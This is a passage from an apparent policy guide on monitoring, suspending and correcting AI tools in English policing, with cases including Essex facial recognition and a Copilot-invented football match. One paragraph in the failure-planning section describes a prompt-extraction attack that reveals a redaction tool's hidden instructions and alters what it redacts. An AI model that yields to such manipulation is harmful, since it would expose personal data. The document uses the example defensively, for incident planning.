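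Disagreement between reviewers is a third sign. The force gives the same outputs to two people separately and compares their verdicts. High agreement looks reassuring, but it is easy to achieve when rejections are rare. Two people who each rejected 2% of transcripts at random would agree on about 96% of them. A common statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

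Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 97% of the transcripts, kappa would be about 0.23, which is poor. A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because they may both miss the same errors. A low kappa may be due to unclear instructions rather than careless reviewers.

These measures work best as reasons to look more closely. If a force turned them into targets, officers could meet the target for changes by making trivial edits, such as moving commas.

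### A monitoring plan for interview transcription

The plan below is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any force. In this example, software transcribes 500 suspect interviews a month, and the interviewing officer checks every transcript against the recording. A *grave error* is one that changes the meaning of an answer or attributes it to the wrong speaker.

Each month, a trained transcriber from a neighbouring force marks 100 ten-minute extracts, 60 from interviews about violent or sexual offences and 40 from other interviews. In tests on the same mix before deployment, the software made a grave error in 2% of extracts, and officers corrected 80% of those errors.

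| Measure | Interval | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts where the software made a grave error | Monthly | 5 or more of 100 | Mark another 200; if the rate is still above 3%, retest the software and refer it to the ethics committee |
| Extracts with a grave error left after the officer's review | Monthly | Any | Correct the transcript and tell the prosecutor |
| The same, added up | Quarterly | 4 or more of 300 | Have a second person check transcripts in serious cases |
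| Planted errors that officers catch | Quarterly | Fewer than 42 of 60 | Give officers more time and training, then measure again |
| Transcripts approved in less than half the recording's length | Weekly | More than 5% | A supervisor checks ten of them against the recording |
| Word error rate by accent, first language and recording equipment | Every six months | 1.5 times the overall rate for any group | Repeat the bias audit for that group |
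| Software version | At every change | Any change | Run the new version on 100 old recordings before officers use it |
| All results, the risk tier and the permitted uses | Yearly | None; the review always takes place | The product manager reports to the ethics committee |

The first trigger is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and noticing problems quickly. If the software still makes grave errors in 2% of extracts, chance alone will produce five or more in about 5% of months, which is roughly one false alarm every 20 months. If the rate doubles to 4%, the chance of reaching the trigger is about 37% a month, so the force will take nearly three months on average to notice. Lowering the trigger to four would raise that chance to 57%, but would also produce a false alarm about every seven months. That might be worthwhile, since a false alarm only means marking another 200 extracts.

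The plan compares groups by word errors because grave errors are too rare. At a grave error rate of 2%, six months of marking would find about 12, far too few to compare several accents.

Marking takes the most time. At the typing speed given earlier, 100 ten-minute extracts take about 67 hours a month, which is about 5% of the 1,250 hours that the software would save on 500 one-hour interviews. A force would need far less checking for minutes of internal meetings, where an annual check of 50 and a quick test of each new version would probably be enough.

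The force should set the triggers before it sees any results, and changing one should need the same approval as deploying the tool. Otherwise managers will be tempted to relax a trigger as soon as the tool sets it off, much as police chiefs abandoned the higher threshold for the national facial recognition search in 2024.

### The promised public register

So far, all of these checks depend on a force being willing to look for faults in a tool it chose. In January 2026 the government announced a register that would list the AI tools police use and describe how forces had made sure they were reliable, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). PoliceAI is to run the register. In June the NPCC said to expect a first version in the autumn, but none seems to have appeared by late November.

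Each entry in the register is supposed to explain what a tool does, why the police use it, what the risks are and how the force reduces them. In its factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the Home Office expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch infers that forces could leave out information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security, and concludes that taking part will not be compulsory. The factsheet is slightly firmer, stating that the government "expects" every chief constable to complete the register and "will act" if they don't, but it doesn't specify how.

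Bland points out that even a complete register of which tools a force uses, and how it governs them, doesn't show whether they worked. He wants the register to include evaluation findings, even negative and inconclusive ones. It would also help to publish each tool's current version number, the date of its last check and any triggers it has crossed. Otherwise an entry could describe tests on software that the supplier has since replaced.

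The public *Scottish AI Register* (2025) lets people follow an AI system from conception to retirement and give feedback on it. A similar register in England might have made it harder to close the Bristol risk models quietly.

### Audits and inspections

The ICO has done the most systematic outside checks so far. In August 2025, it published its first audit of police facial recognition, covering South Wales Police and Gwent Police. The ICO (2025) said the result did not "give the green light to all police forces". It had agreed the scope with the two forces beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*, and a problem that neither side thought of would probably fall outside that scope.

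The ICO audited five forces and found that they met the expected standards in some areas but that compliance was inconsistent overall (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*). Checking accuracy and reducing bias was one of the areas that needed improvement.

A favourable data protection audit is no substitute for measuring a tool's errors. Essex Police had already paused its live facial recognition over accuracy and bias risks when auditors found a reasonable level of assurance on data protection, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. The auditors noted that a working group and a strategic board had been monitoring the risks. This is a sign of good controls, but good controls don't guarantee that the software is accurate or unbiased.

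The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, inspects all 43 forces and grades aspects of their performance, according to the Cambridgeshire PCC's *HMICFRS updates and overview of publications* (2026). It could ask each force for its monitoring plan, its results from the last year and a record of the action it took after each breach. A force with no breaches would deserve particular attention because its triggers may be too lax.

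The government's planned oversight body for biometrics would have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), but it probably won't cover transcription or summary tools. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, wants more detail on the body's powers over audits, inspections and compliance, Biometric Update reports. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that the planned codes of practice offer little legal accountability if someone breaches them.

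### A national standards body or 43 chief constables

*New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025), by the law reform organisation JUSTICE, proposes an independent central body for police AI generally. The body would set mandatory technical and governance standards, help forces test tools against them, and make sure products bought from private companies meet them. The standards would be in statutory codes, like those of the Forensic Science Regulator, and a citizens' panel or assembly would give the public a say.

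JUSTICE's best evidence for outside testing comes from a tool that alerts police to gunfire. Its claimed accuracy was 97%, but an independent review put it at 14%. Few forces could find such a gap themselves, and it would be wasteful for all 43 to try. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that the PROBabLE Futures researchers have since called for independent national evaluation of AI tools beyond facial recognition.

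PoliceAI now does part of this job, and its interim director, Alex Murray, backed JUSTICE's proposal when he was the NPCC's lead on AI. But PoliceAI can't require a force to meet a standard, and it has to get AI adopted quickly as well as judge whether it works. Statewatch reports that Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, wants PoliceAI to evaluate tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire". Because PoliceAI has to promote adoption, it is not an ideal judge of whether to withdraw a tool it has already recommended.

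There is a good case for leaving decisions to chief constables, who know their own data, staff and workload. A tool that passed a national test can still fail on local cases. Chief constables also answer for what happens if a tool is wrong or if they do without it. A national body could be slow to approve a useful tool, and its approval could make forces complacent about their own checks. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argued in June 2026 that the police shouldn't have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology.

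Cardoso agrees with Rowley on that point but draws a different conclusion. She wants one legal framework that can adapt to new technology, and a regulator with the power to hold forces to account. JUSTICE's statutory codes could work similarly, since the body could revise a code without a new Act for each tool. Rowley's argument is therefore weaker against JUSTICE's proposal than against a separate law for every technology.

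The government also objects to 43 separate decisions, saying they have left policing "radically under-utilising technology and data". JUSTICE worries more about too little control than too little technology, but both problems are reasons to do the testing once and share the results.

It would be most sensible for an independent body to decide how forces measure errors, set minimum standards for high-risk uses and inspect the results. Chief constables would still decide whether to use a tool that met the standards, and would set stricter triggers where their cases were harder. They would also have to keep taking samples, because tests at a national laboratory won't detect local faults, such as a failing microphone in one custody suite.

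## Planning for failure, suspension and fallback

Monitoring can show that a tool has gone wrong, but someone then has to switch it off, do its work another way and repair the damage. The College of Policing tells forces to have contingency plans in case they find an unacceptable risk, but leaves them to decide who may suspend a tool and what has to happen before officers use it again. Those decisions depend partly on how the tool has failed.

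### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | First response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool stops | The transcription service goes down | Start the manual work | Too few people can still do it |
| Wrong outputs go unnoticed | An update makes domestic abuse scores too low | Suspend the tool and save its logs | The errors are already in case files |
| The tool leaks data or someone attacks it | An intruder changes what the redaction software removes | Cut off access and preserve the evidence | At first, nobody knows what has left the force |
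| The tool becomes unlawful to use | A court finds that the force has no legal basis for it | Stop that use and consult lawyers | The tool still works, so staff want to keep it |

Staff notice an outage almost immediately. The harm depends on the task, since a force can wait a day for most transcripts but not for domestic abuse triage. Wrong outputs can do more damage than an outage because officers keep acting on them, sometimes for months.

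A tool can also appear to work normally after an attack. Calder and colleagues describe a *prompt extraction* attack, in which someone gets a large language model to reveal its hidden instructions. An attacker could learn which kinds of information a redaction tool removes, then use further prompts to change the list. The tool would still black out other text but might leave addresses visible. The force would have to recheck every file redacted since the attack. If personal data has leaked, the Data Protection Act normally gives the force 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the ICO.

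Using a tool can become unlawful even if the tool makes no mistakes. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police lost on the equality duty although nobody had shown that its software was biased. The plan for legal failure should therefore give the force's lawyers the power to stop the use of a tool, however accurate it is. They also need to advise on whether officers may rely on outputs it has already produced.

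### From the first doubt to the restart

It should be easier to suspend a tool than to restart it. An unnecessary suspension usually means some hours of manual work, whereas a faulty tool could lead to a wrongful arrest. A force could let any duty inspector suspend a high-risk tool on reasonable suspicion and have the product manager review that decision the next working day. After a serious failure, only the chief constable or a chief officer acting for them should be able to approve a restart.

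The evidence for suspending a tool might be a breach of a preset limit, a supplier's warning, a report from staff or a few outputs that nobody can explain. One transcript with a grave error is not enough if the software normally makes such an error in 2% of transcripts. Three in a row would be enough, because at that rate, if the errors were independent, all three transcripts in a set would contain one only about once in 125,000 sets.

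Suspending a tool can also be more dangerous than leaving it on. If a triage tool has become slightly less accurate and nobody is available to grade reports by hand, the inspector may do better to keep using it, tell officers to distrust low scores and call in more staff. The plan should state the minimum number of people needed to suspend the tool safely.

Many tools run in the background, so removing the icon from officers' screens does not stop the processing. IT staff also have to cut the feed of new data, hold any unused outputs and mark any suspect outputs that officers can still see. Surrey and Sussex already require a tested way to halt a tool immediately.

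Before the supplier repairs anything, the force should save the logs, prompts, settings and version number. Calder and colleagues warn that a force may not have recorded a tool's version and settings, or that the version may no longer be available. The supplier may also have gone out of business or not reply. The force could then struggle to show a court how the tool produced a piece of evidence.

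The next step is to check every system that uses the tool's output, which is why the College wants forces to map in advance the effects of stopping a tool. If transcription stops, the translation and summary tools may stop too. It is worse if they keep running on incomplete input. For example, a case management system might treat a missing risk score as zero and put a victim at the bottom of the queue. The map won't include some links, such as when an officer pastes text into a public translation website.

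Officers using the tool need to hear about the suspension first, then the next shift and the owners of linked systems. The force should tell prosecutors the same day if the outputs may have become evidence, and partner agencies if they received any. The ethics committee and the police and crime commissioner can usually wait until the next working day.

Before a restart, the chief officer should see evidence that:

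- the team has found the cause and can reproduce the fault
- the repaired version passes the original tests and handles the failed cases correctly
- staff have traced the affected cases and corrected the urgent ones
- the legal basis and the impact assessments still hold
- somebody will check a larger sample for the first few weeks

If nobody can reproduce the fault, a clean test is much weaker evidence that the tool is fixed, because the conditions that caused the fault may return. The force could then restart the tool only for low-risk work, or keep it off.

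### How Essex suspended and restarted its cameras

Essex Police's suspension of live facial recognition, which began in 2025, is the only one known to have been in force in 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the force last used its cameras on 26 August 2025, and the public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit.

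Essex Police had commissioned two studies of its facial recognition software, which was made by the Israeli company Corsight. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, describes the first, in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. The cameras identified about half of the people on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force paused deployments after receiving these results, while it investigated them and waited for the second study, by the National Physical Laboratory.

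The force applied a reasonable standard of evidence for a suspension. It acted on a "potential bias" reported in one study without waiting for the other, which arrived three months later and found no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65.

The force then consulted Corsight, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, the national police lead for facial recognition and a local data ethics committee. The scientific adviser saw no case for a threshold above 55, because a higher one would make the cameras miss more offenders. The committee advised the force not to favour either study. The ICO had also said the force must reduce the risks before it used the cameras again. Essex revised its policies, set the threshold at 55 and promised to keep reviewing its alerts and their outcomes.

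Deployments resumed in April 2026, but the restart conditions have weaknesses. The threshold of 55 is the setting at which Cambridge found the disparity. At that setting, the cameras' rate of correct identification was 14.2 percentage points higher for Black participants than for white ones, according to ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* (2026). Corsight says it has since reduced the disparity, but the force's account includes no independent test of the improved software.

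Reviewing alerts also can't detect this kind of bias, because suspects the cameras miss don't trigger alerts. Essex doesn't normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, so it can't compare the demographics of the people it finds with those of the people it is looking for. It would have to repeat the test with volunteers. The ICO wants all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist.

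Essex Police also says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false matches. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the cameras misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up about a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black only about 3% of the time. Six errors are too few to settle the question, but they are some evidence of disproportionate false matches.

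Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the cameras have scanned 353,000 faces since the restart without a false match, but the figures come from Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory had measured about one false match per 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000 images, a rate that would produce about 60 false matches in 353,000 faces. Shorter watchlists or better software could explain much of the difference, and an independent count would show whether they do.

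### Enough people who can still do the work

Essex could do without its cameras for months because officers had other ways to look for wanted people. A force that has reorganised its staff around a tool is less able to stop using it.

In the earlier transcription example, staff spend 750 hours a month checking the software's transcripts of 500 one-hour interviews. Typing them all by hand would take 2,000 hours. If the force keeps only enough staff for the checking, they can type about 187 interviews during a month-long outage, and the other 313 have to wait.

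The backlog lasts much longer than the outage. If staff can spare 10% of their time once the tool is back, they have 75 hours a month for old interviews, enough to check 50. Clearing the backlog would take about six months. A fallback plan should therefore rank the work in advance, so that staff type the interviews of people in custody first and write only short notes for minor cases. The force could also arrange to borrow typists from neighbouring forces, but this would not work if they all use the same supplier and lose the service on the same day.

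Having enough people doesn't help if they have forgotten how to do the task or never learned. Sergeants who always grade domestic abuse reports with a score in front of them could lose the skill, as the doctors in Poland seem to have done after working with AI. Newer sergeants may never have graded one without it. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that less experienced officers develop their skills both with and without the tool before they rely on it fully.

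One way to do both is to have each sergeant grade reports for one shift a month with the tool's scores hidden. An experienced colleague would mark some of the grades, and the force would keep a list of the people who had passed recently. Every shift, including nights and weekends, should have enough of those people. This uses some of the time the tool was supposed to save, so the force should count it as a running cost before it buys the tool.

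### Wrong outputs already in case files

Switching off a tool doesn't remove its errors from statements, charge decisions and court papers. In their March 2026 paper on large language models in policing, Calder and colleagues follow these errors through the criminal justice system in England and Wales. They identify 15 police tasks that such models could do and 17 risks, with 42 examples of how those risks might harm a case. They don't estimate how often any of this happens, but a force could use the examples to work out where it would have to look for errors after switching off a tool.

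An error can make a weak case look stronger, or stop a case that should continue. If a summary leaves out a threat, the police may close the case or charge a lesser offence. A force could easily overlook these cases, because no defence lawyer will look for the mistake and the victim may never know the reason for the decision. The search for affected cases therefore has to include closed ones.

#### Finding the cases

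The force first uses the logs to list every output the tool produced while it was faulty. Suppose its transcription software has been dropping the word "not" for three months. At 500 interviews a month, there would be 1,500 transcripts, and comparing them all with the recordings would take 2,250 hours.

The force should first check cases in which someone is in custody or about to be sentenced, then those with a hearing or charging decision soon. For the rest, a second transcription product could produce new versions, and staff could check the passages where the two differ. If 1,300 transcripts pass this check, the force still needs to check a random sample of them by hand. Finding no errors in a sample of 150 would give it about 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are wrong, which could still mean up to 26 faulty transcripts. That may be tolerable for minor cases that never led to a charge,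 but if someone is in prison, the force should check the transcript in full.

The force also has to trace the errors through every copy. A false sentence in a witness statement can enter the case summary that goes to prosecutors. When a defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial to test the evidence, and the prosecution may base its account at the sentencing hearing on that summary. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. The same information can later affect which prison the person is sent to and whether they get parole. A force therefore can't assume that the courts will find its errors, and it may have to send corrections to probation and prison staff too.

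#### Correcting the record without hiding the error

Overwriting a faulty AI draft with the corrected version would be a mistake. Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool called ADA, which drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft described someone as "a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. According to Calder and colleagues, even if an officer corrects a draft like this before the statement is final, the original draft should go on the schedule of unused material, which lists items that the police hold but the prosecution doesn't rely on.

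The defence can then use the draft to suggest that the witness changed their story. A correction note could help to prevent this by giving the wrong passage, the right one, the time in the recording where anyone can check it, the tool's version and the name of the person who made the change. Without a recording, the force can check the draft only against people's memories, which is a good reason not to use such a tool for unrecorded interviews.

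Keeping every version of each transcript and statement added to the workload of Hertfordshire's disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service, because the force found that it had to disclose them all. There is still no consensus on how to treat intermediate drafts and prompts. A force should agree an approach with prosecutors before it adopts a drafting tool, because it can't recover a draft that the software has deleted.

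#### Telling prosecutors and the defence

The force should warn prosecutors as soon as it knows that a group of cases is suspect, without waiting to check them all, because prosecutors may want to postpone a hearing or a charging decision. The force can send details of each case later, and prosecutors can pass them to the defence.

Defence lawyers need this information even when the police remain sure that the suspect is guilty, because they base their advice on how to plead partly on the strength of the evidence. A false admission in a transcript could have persuaded somebody to plead guilty. False passages are a particular problem in magistrates' courts, where the magistrates decide both what evidence to allow and whether the defendant is guilty. They may have read a false passage before anyone withdrew it, and it may still influence them.

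#### Reviewing arrests and charges

For each affected decision, the force should ask whether an officer would have made it without the faulty output. The officer who made the decision should not be the one to answer, because they have an interest in finding that nothing would have changed. The force could give a colleague the file with the output corrected or removed, and ask them to decide afresh before they learn what happened.

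If other evidence still supports an arrest or charge, the case can continue with the correction on file. If not, the police should release anyone they are holding and ask prosecutors to reconsider the charge. If a court has already convicted someone, prosecutors and the defence need the corrected evidence so that they can consider an appeal. As part of the same review, the police should reopen cases that officers dropped because the tool had left something out.

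### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police had to trace an AI error in public, and there is no sign that it had a plan for doing so. The error concerned the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv's visit to Birmingham to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025.

The force first planned for the visiting supporters to attend. It changed its mind after looking into disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax. On 1 October an officer discussed that disorder with Dutch police in a video meeting that nobody recorded. He turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away.

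The force then advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which makes recommendations to the city council about safety at matches. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the visiting supporters out. The force replied on 10 October with questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). On 16 October the group advised that no Maccabi supporters should attend.

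After heavy public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider the matter on 24 October and asked for the evidence in writing. The force's report included a false claim, generated by Microsoft Copilot, that Maccabi Tel Aviv had played West Ham United in November 2023.

The invented match appeared only after the original decision, so it can't have caused the ban, though it was part of the case for keeping it. The AI-derived claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more because the force had them before 16 October. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that officers had not repeated the inaccuracies in that day's oral briefing. But Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation.

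#### How the error passed review

The commander who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force, but some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence unit. The commander responsible for intelligence wasn't involved in preparing it. Anyone who looked up the West Ham fixture would have found that it didn't exist.

Cooke attributed the force's poor judgement to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. The officers already thought Maccabi supporters were unusually dangerous. The safety group didn't catch the errors either, and the committee criticised it for failing to challenge the police. The evidence the committee saw suggested that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, so the force can't have set a check for it.

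AI caused only some of the report's errors. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and identified Copilot as the source of one, the match. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. But the chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed as a "professional assumption". Dutch police told inspectors that the figure was 1,200. The report also said Maccabi supporters had thrown people into a river, when the Dutch account was that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. Checking each claim against its source would have caught both the match and the assumption about officer numbers, but banning Copilot would not have corrected the assumption.

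#### What the force said about the source

On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that an officer had found the match through Google. By then, others in the force knew about Copilot, and one person had told the inspectors. Guildford corrected his evidence and apologised in a letter on 12 January.

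The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him. It still found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in his failure to establish the facts between the two hearings. He seems to have relied on what colleagues told him. A log of prompts and answers would probably have settled the question in a day and shown what else in the report came from the same searches.

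#### What followed

Cooke published preliminary findings on 14 January. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part in the recommendation. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said the same day that she had no confidence in Guildford. It was the first time in two decades that a home secretary had said this of a police leader, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

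Guildford stepped down and the force apologised (Hello Rayo, *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*). The police complaints watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, began investigating the officers' conduct. In its report of 22 February, the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" and told the next chief constable to prioritise transparency and attention to detail.

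### A drill for a Saturday night

West Midlands had weeks to find out what had gone wrong, but a force using a domestic abuse triage tool may have only minutes, so it needs to practise. The illustrative drill below uses copies of old reports on a training system, and the organisers know which victims were in serious danger. Extra staff handle the real reports that night.

In this exercise, a faulty update at 18:00 has made the tool give low scores to dangerous cases. Six reports arrive every hour, and grading one properly by hand takes 15 minutes. Two trained graders are on duty.

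| Time | Event | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | A sergeant finds two reports of strangulation near the bottom of the queue | She tells the duty inspector |
| 21:50 | The inspector suspends the tool | He acts without waiting for the supplier's opinion |
| 21:55 | IT staff cut the feed and save the logs | Every score since 18:00 changes to "not graded" |
| 22:00 | The logs show 24 affected reports | One grader spends two minutes on each, looking for signs such as strangulation, weapons or threats to kill, and sends officers at once where needed; the other takes new reports |
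| 22:48 | The quick check ends | Full grading of the 24 begins |
| 23:00 | A third grader arrives from home | The three share both queues, the most worrying reports first |
| 01:00 | The supplier says it has fixed the fault | The tool stays off |

Sending officers to all 24 addresses immediately would be the most cautious response, but at two hours a visit it would take 48 officer-hours and could delay help for the people in most danger. The quick check takes one grader 48 minutes.

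Between 22:00 and 02:00, the graders have 24 old reports and 24 new ones to grade. Grading them takes 12 hours, and the quick check brings the total to 12.8. With the third grader, the team has 11 hours available and finishes the night about seven reports behind. A single grader would finish about 35 behind. The force therefore needs a call-out list of people who can come in on a Saturday night.

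The organisers can add complications. An officer has already closed one of the 24 reports because of its low score, so somebody has to reopen it. The system has automatically sent another score to the council's children's services, so somebody has to tell the duty social worker there that it is wrong. If a score has reached a prosecutor or a probation officer, they need a correction too, because an assessment that is too low could contribute to someone's release.

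The force also shouldn't assume that the fault began at 18:00. On Sunday, a grader could recheck 29 reports from before the update. If the tool was already getting one in ten wrong, the grader would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The organisers should time how long it takes to suspend the tool and to reach the victims in serious danger, and check whether the team found all 24 reports. They should also ask the sergeant who comes on duty on Sunday morning which scores she can trust. If she doesn't know, the handover needs fixing. The supplier's repair can wait until Monday. The product manager can then test it on the 24 failed reports and the original test cases before a chief officer decides whether to restart the tool.

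## How staff raise concerns about a tool

In the Saturday-night drill, the sergeant who found two strangulation reports near the bottom of the queue knew whom to tell, and the inspector suspended the tool ten minutes later. On an ordinary shift, an officer who notices something odd in a transcript will probably correct it without telling anyone. The College of Policing expects force policy to include "avenues for users of AI to raise concerns" but doesn't describe any, so a force has to design its own.

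### A wrong output, a pattern and a misuse

An officer who finds that a tool has changed "I did not hit him" to "I did hit him" has found a *wrong output*. It is urgent to find out where the sentence has gone, because if a summariser or a prosecutor already has it, someone has to correct that copy within hours. The officer on the case is usually best placed to do this.

A pattern of wrong outputs is hard for any one user to see. If 50 officers use the transcription tool for 500 interviews a month between them, 2% of the transcripts contain a grave error, and officers notice 80% of those, the force as a whole notices eight errors a month, but each officer notices only about one every six months. If the error rate doubles, each officer notices about one every three months, and few people would conclude anything from that.

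Suppose the number of errors that officers across the force notice in a tool rises from 8 a month to 16. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in fewer than 1% of months. If officers report only a quarter of the errors they notice, the recorded total rises from 2 to 4, and chance alone would produce 4 or more in about one month in seven, which makes the rise much harder to detect. Officers therefore need to report the errors they notice, and the reports need to reach one person who sees them all, normally the product manager.

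The product manager should not judge whether a tool is unlawful or whether a colleague is misusing it, because the manager may have approved that use. An analyst could reasonably have objected to the data behind the Bristol risk models even if every score had been right. Liberty reports that the database held data on over 90% of the city's population, including mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. The force's lawyers and data protection officer need to hear that kind of objection.

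Staff should report suspected misuse to the professional standards department, which investigates officers' conduct. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, forces in England and Wales were ordered in June 2026 to stop using AI tools in court statements and other criminal justice tasks. An officer who sees a colleague ignoring such an order should report it as misconduct, even if the statement is accurate.

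Staff can use one form instead of three, selecting the type of concern so that it goes to the right person. If every concern went to one inbox, a report of an urgent error could wait behind an argument about policy, and a complaint about the product manager would go to that same manager.

### What happened when Horizon's users reported faults

The Post Office had a reporting route for Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the subpostmasters who ran the branches could ring a helpline. Many later told the public inquiry that helpline staff had said nobody else had the problem. The Post Office demanded the missing money from subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

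In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The evidence included a 2006 email in which a Fujitsu support engineer wrote that one fault had existed for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. The supplier's own staff knew of a pattern, while branch operators who called to report problems thought they were the only ones affected. When operators were prosecuted over shortfalls, courts presumed that the computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Other users' fault reports would have been good evidence, but the defendants didn't have them.

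The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the software could make errors. The Post Office still treated the software's data as accurate. This was easier because it suspected callers of theft, so their reports of faults sounded like excuses.

Officers have less reason to report a police tool's errors than subpostmasters had to keep complaining about Horizon, because the subpostmasters lost their own money and liberty. An officer who sees a wrong transcript loses nothing by correcting it without reporting the error, and the suspect, who has the most to lose, can't report it through police software. This is a good reason for the force to accept reports from defence lawyers and the public through the same system as staff, as the College's requirement for an outside complaints process implies.

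### From the report button to an answer

The scheme below is illustrative and doesn't come from any force. A button beside each output opens a short form, and the software fills in the user, the time, the tool's version, the output, the prompt and a link to the source. The officer adds:

- what is wrong, and what the output should have been
- how they know, such as the time in the recording
- whether anyone has received the output or acted on it
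- whether they have seen the same fault before

A report needs to describe the specific error so that the product manager can investigate it. "At 22:10 the suspect says he did not hit him, and the transcript says he did. Corrected, but the summary had already gone to the prosecutor" is nearly as quick to write as "Transcription rubbish again", and it gives enough detail for someone to act at once. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that officers who are short of time are more likely to rely on outputs without checking them. The same officers will be the first to give up on a long form, so the form should take about a minute to complete.

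Officers needn't report minor transcription errors, such as a missing "um", because the tool's logs already record their corrections. When they do report a fault, they should use case numbers instead of names, since the supplier may read the report. If the fault affected evidence, the force should also keep the report with the case file, because prosecutors may have to disclose it to the defence.

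| Report | First response | Who handles it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may be in danger or wrongly in custody | 15 minutes, at any hour | Duty inspector | Correct the decision; consider suspending the tool |
| Grave error in evidence | One working day | Product manager and the officer on the case | Trace the copies and tell the prosecutor |
| Suspected pattern | Five working days | Product manager | Mark a sample; take a confirmed pattern to the ethics committee |
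| Misuse by a colleague | Two working days | Professional standards | Assess as possible misconduct |
| Tool or use may be unlawful | Two working days | Lawyers and data protection officer | Advise a chief officer |

The 15-minute response works only if the report reaches someone on duty. A product manager who works weekdays would not see an email sent at 21:40 on a Saturday in time, so submitting the form should also trigger a call to the control room.

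Triage starts with the harm, and then the product manager looks for similar reports. Two complaints about the word "not" from different police stations may stem from the same update. Faults can also occur in several forces at once, so the manager should ask the supplier whether other customers have reported the same thing. The contract should require the supplier to answer in full. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, includes the principle that oversight bodies should be able to get the information they need without going to court, and that contracts should support this.

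The product manager may have spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt the tool, and will be tempted to blame users for its faults. CENTRIC recommends that people who hold AI to account have some independence from the line management of those who buy and run it, though it accepts that complete independence within one organisation is almost impossible. A force could at least require someone outside the project to agree before anyone closes a serious report as user error. It could also send any report that misses its deadline to the AI lead, and then to a chief officer.

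The force should then tell the person who raised the concern what it found and what it changed, even if the output was right. All users should be able to see a list of open faults, without case details. Callers to the Horizon helpline who were told that nobody else had their problem would have found that much harder to believe if they had been able to read such a list.

#### A route outside the line of command

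An officer who thinks an inspector is misusing a tool needs to be able to report it to someone else. The armed forces have the same problem with rank. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Raising a Concern Policy* (2025) makes a confidential hotline the main route for whistleblowing. Whistleblowers can instead go to nominated officers trained to handle concerns, and one of the department's most senior civil servants oversees the process.

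A police force could nominate the chair of the ethics committee and someone in the police and crime commissioner's office to receive concerns in confidence. Staff can't raise these concerns through the tool's report button, because it records who pressed it. Leaving out the reporter's name may not be enough to protect their identity. If only one officer interviewed the suspect, the transcript number identifies that officer, so the person who receives the concern should ask the reporter which details are safe to pass on.

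### What officers must report, and what protects them

*The Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020* require police officers to "report, challenge or take action against" conduct by colleagues that falls below the Standards of Professional Behaviour. The Home Office's *Conduct, Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2020), the statutory guidance on police standards, has a chapter on this duty and on whistleblowing.

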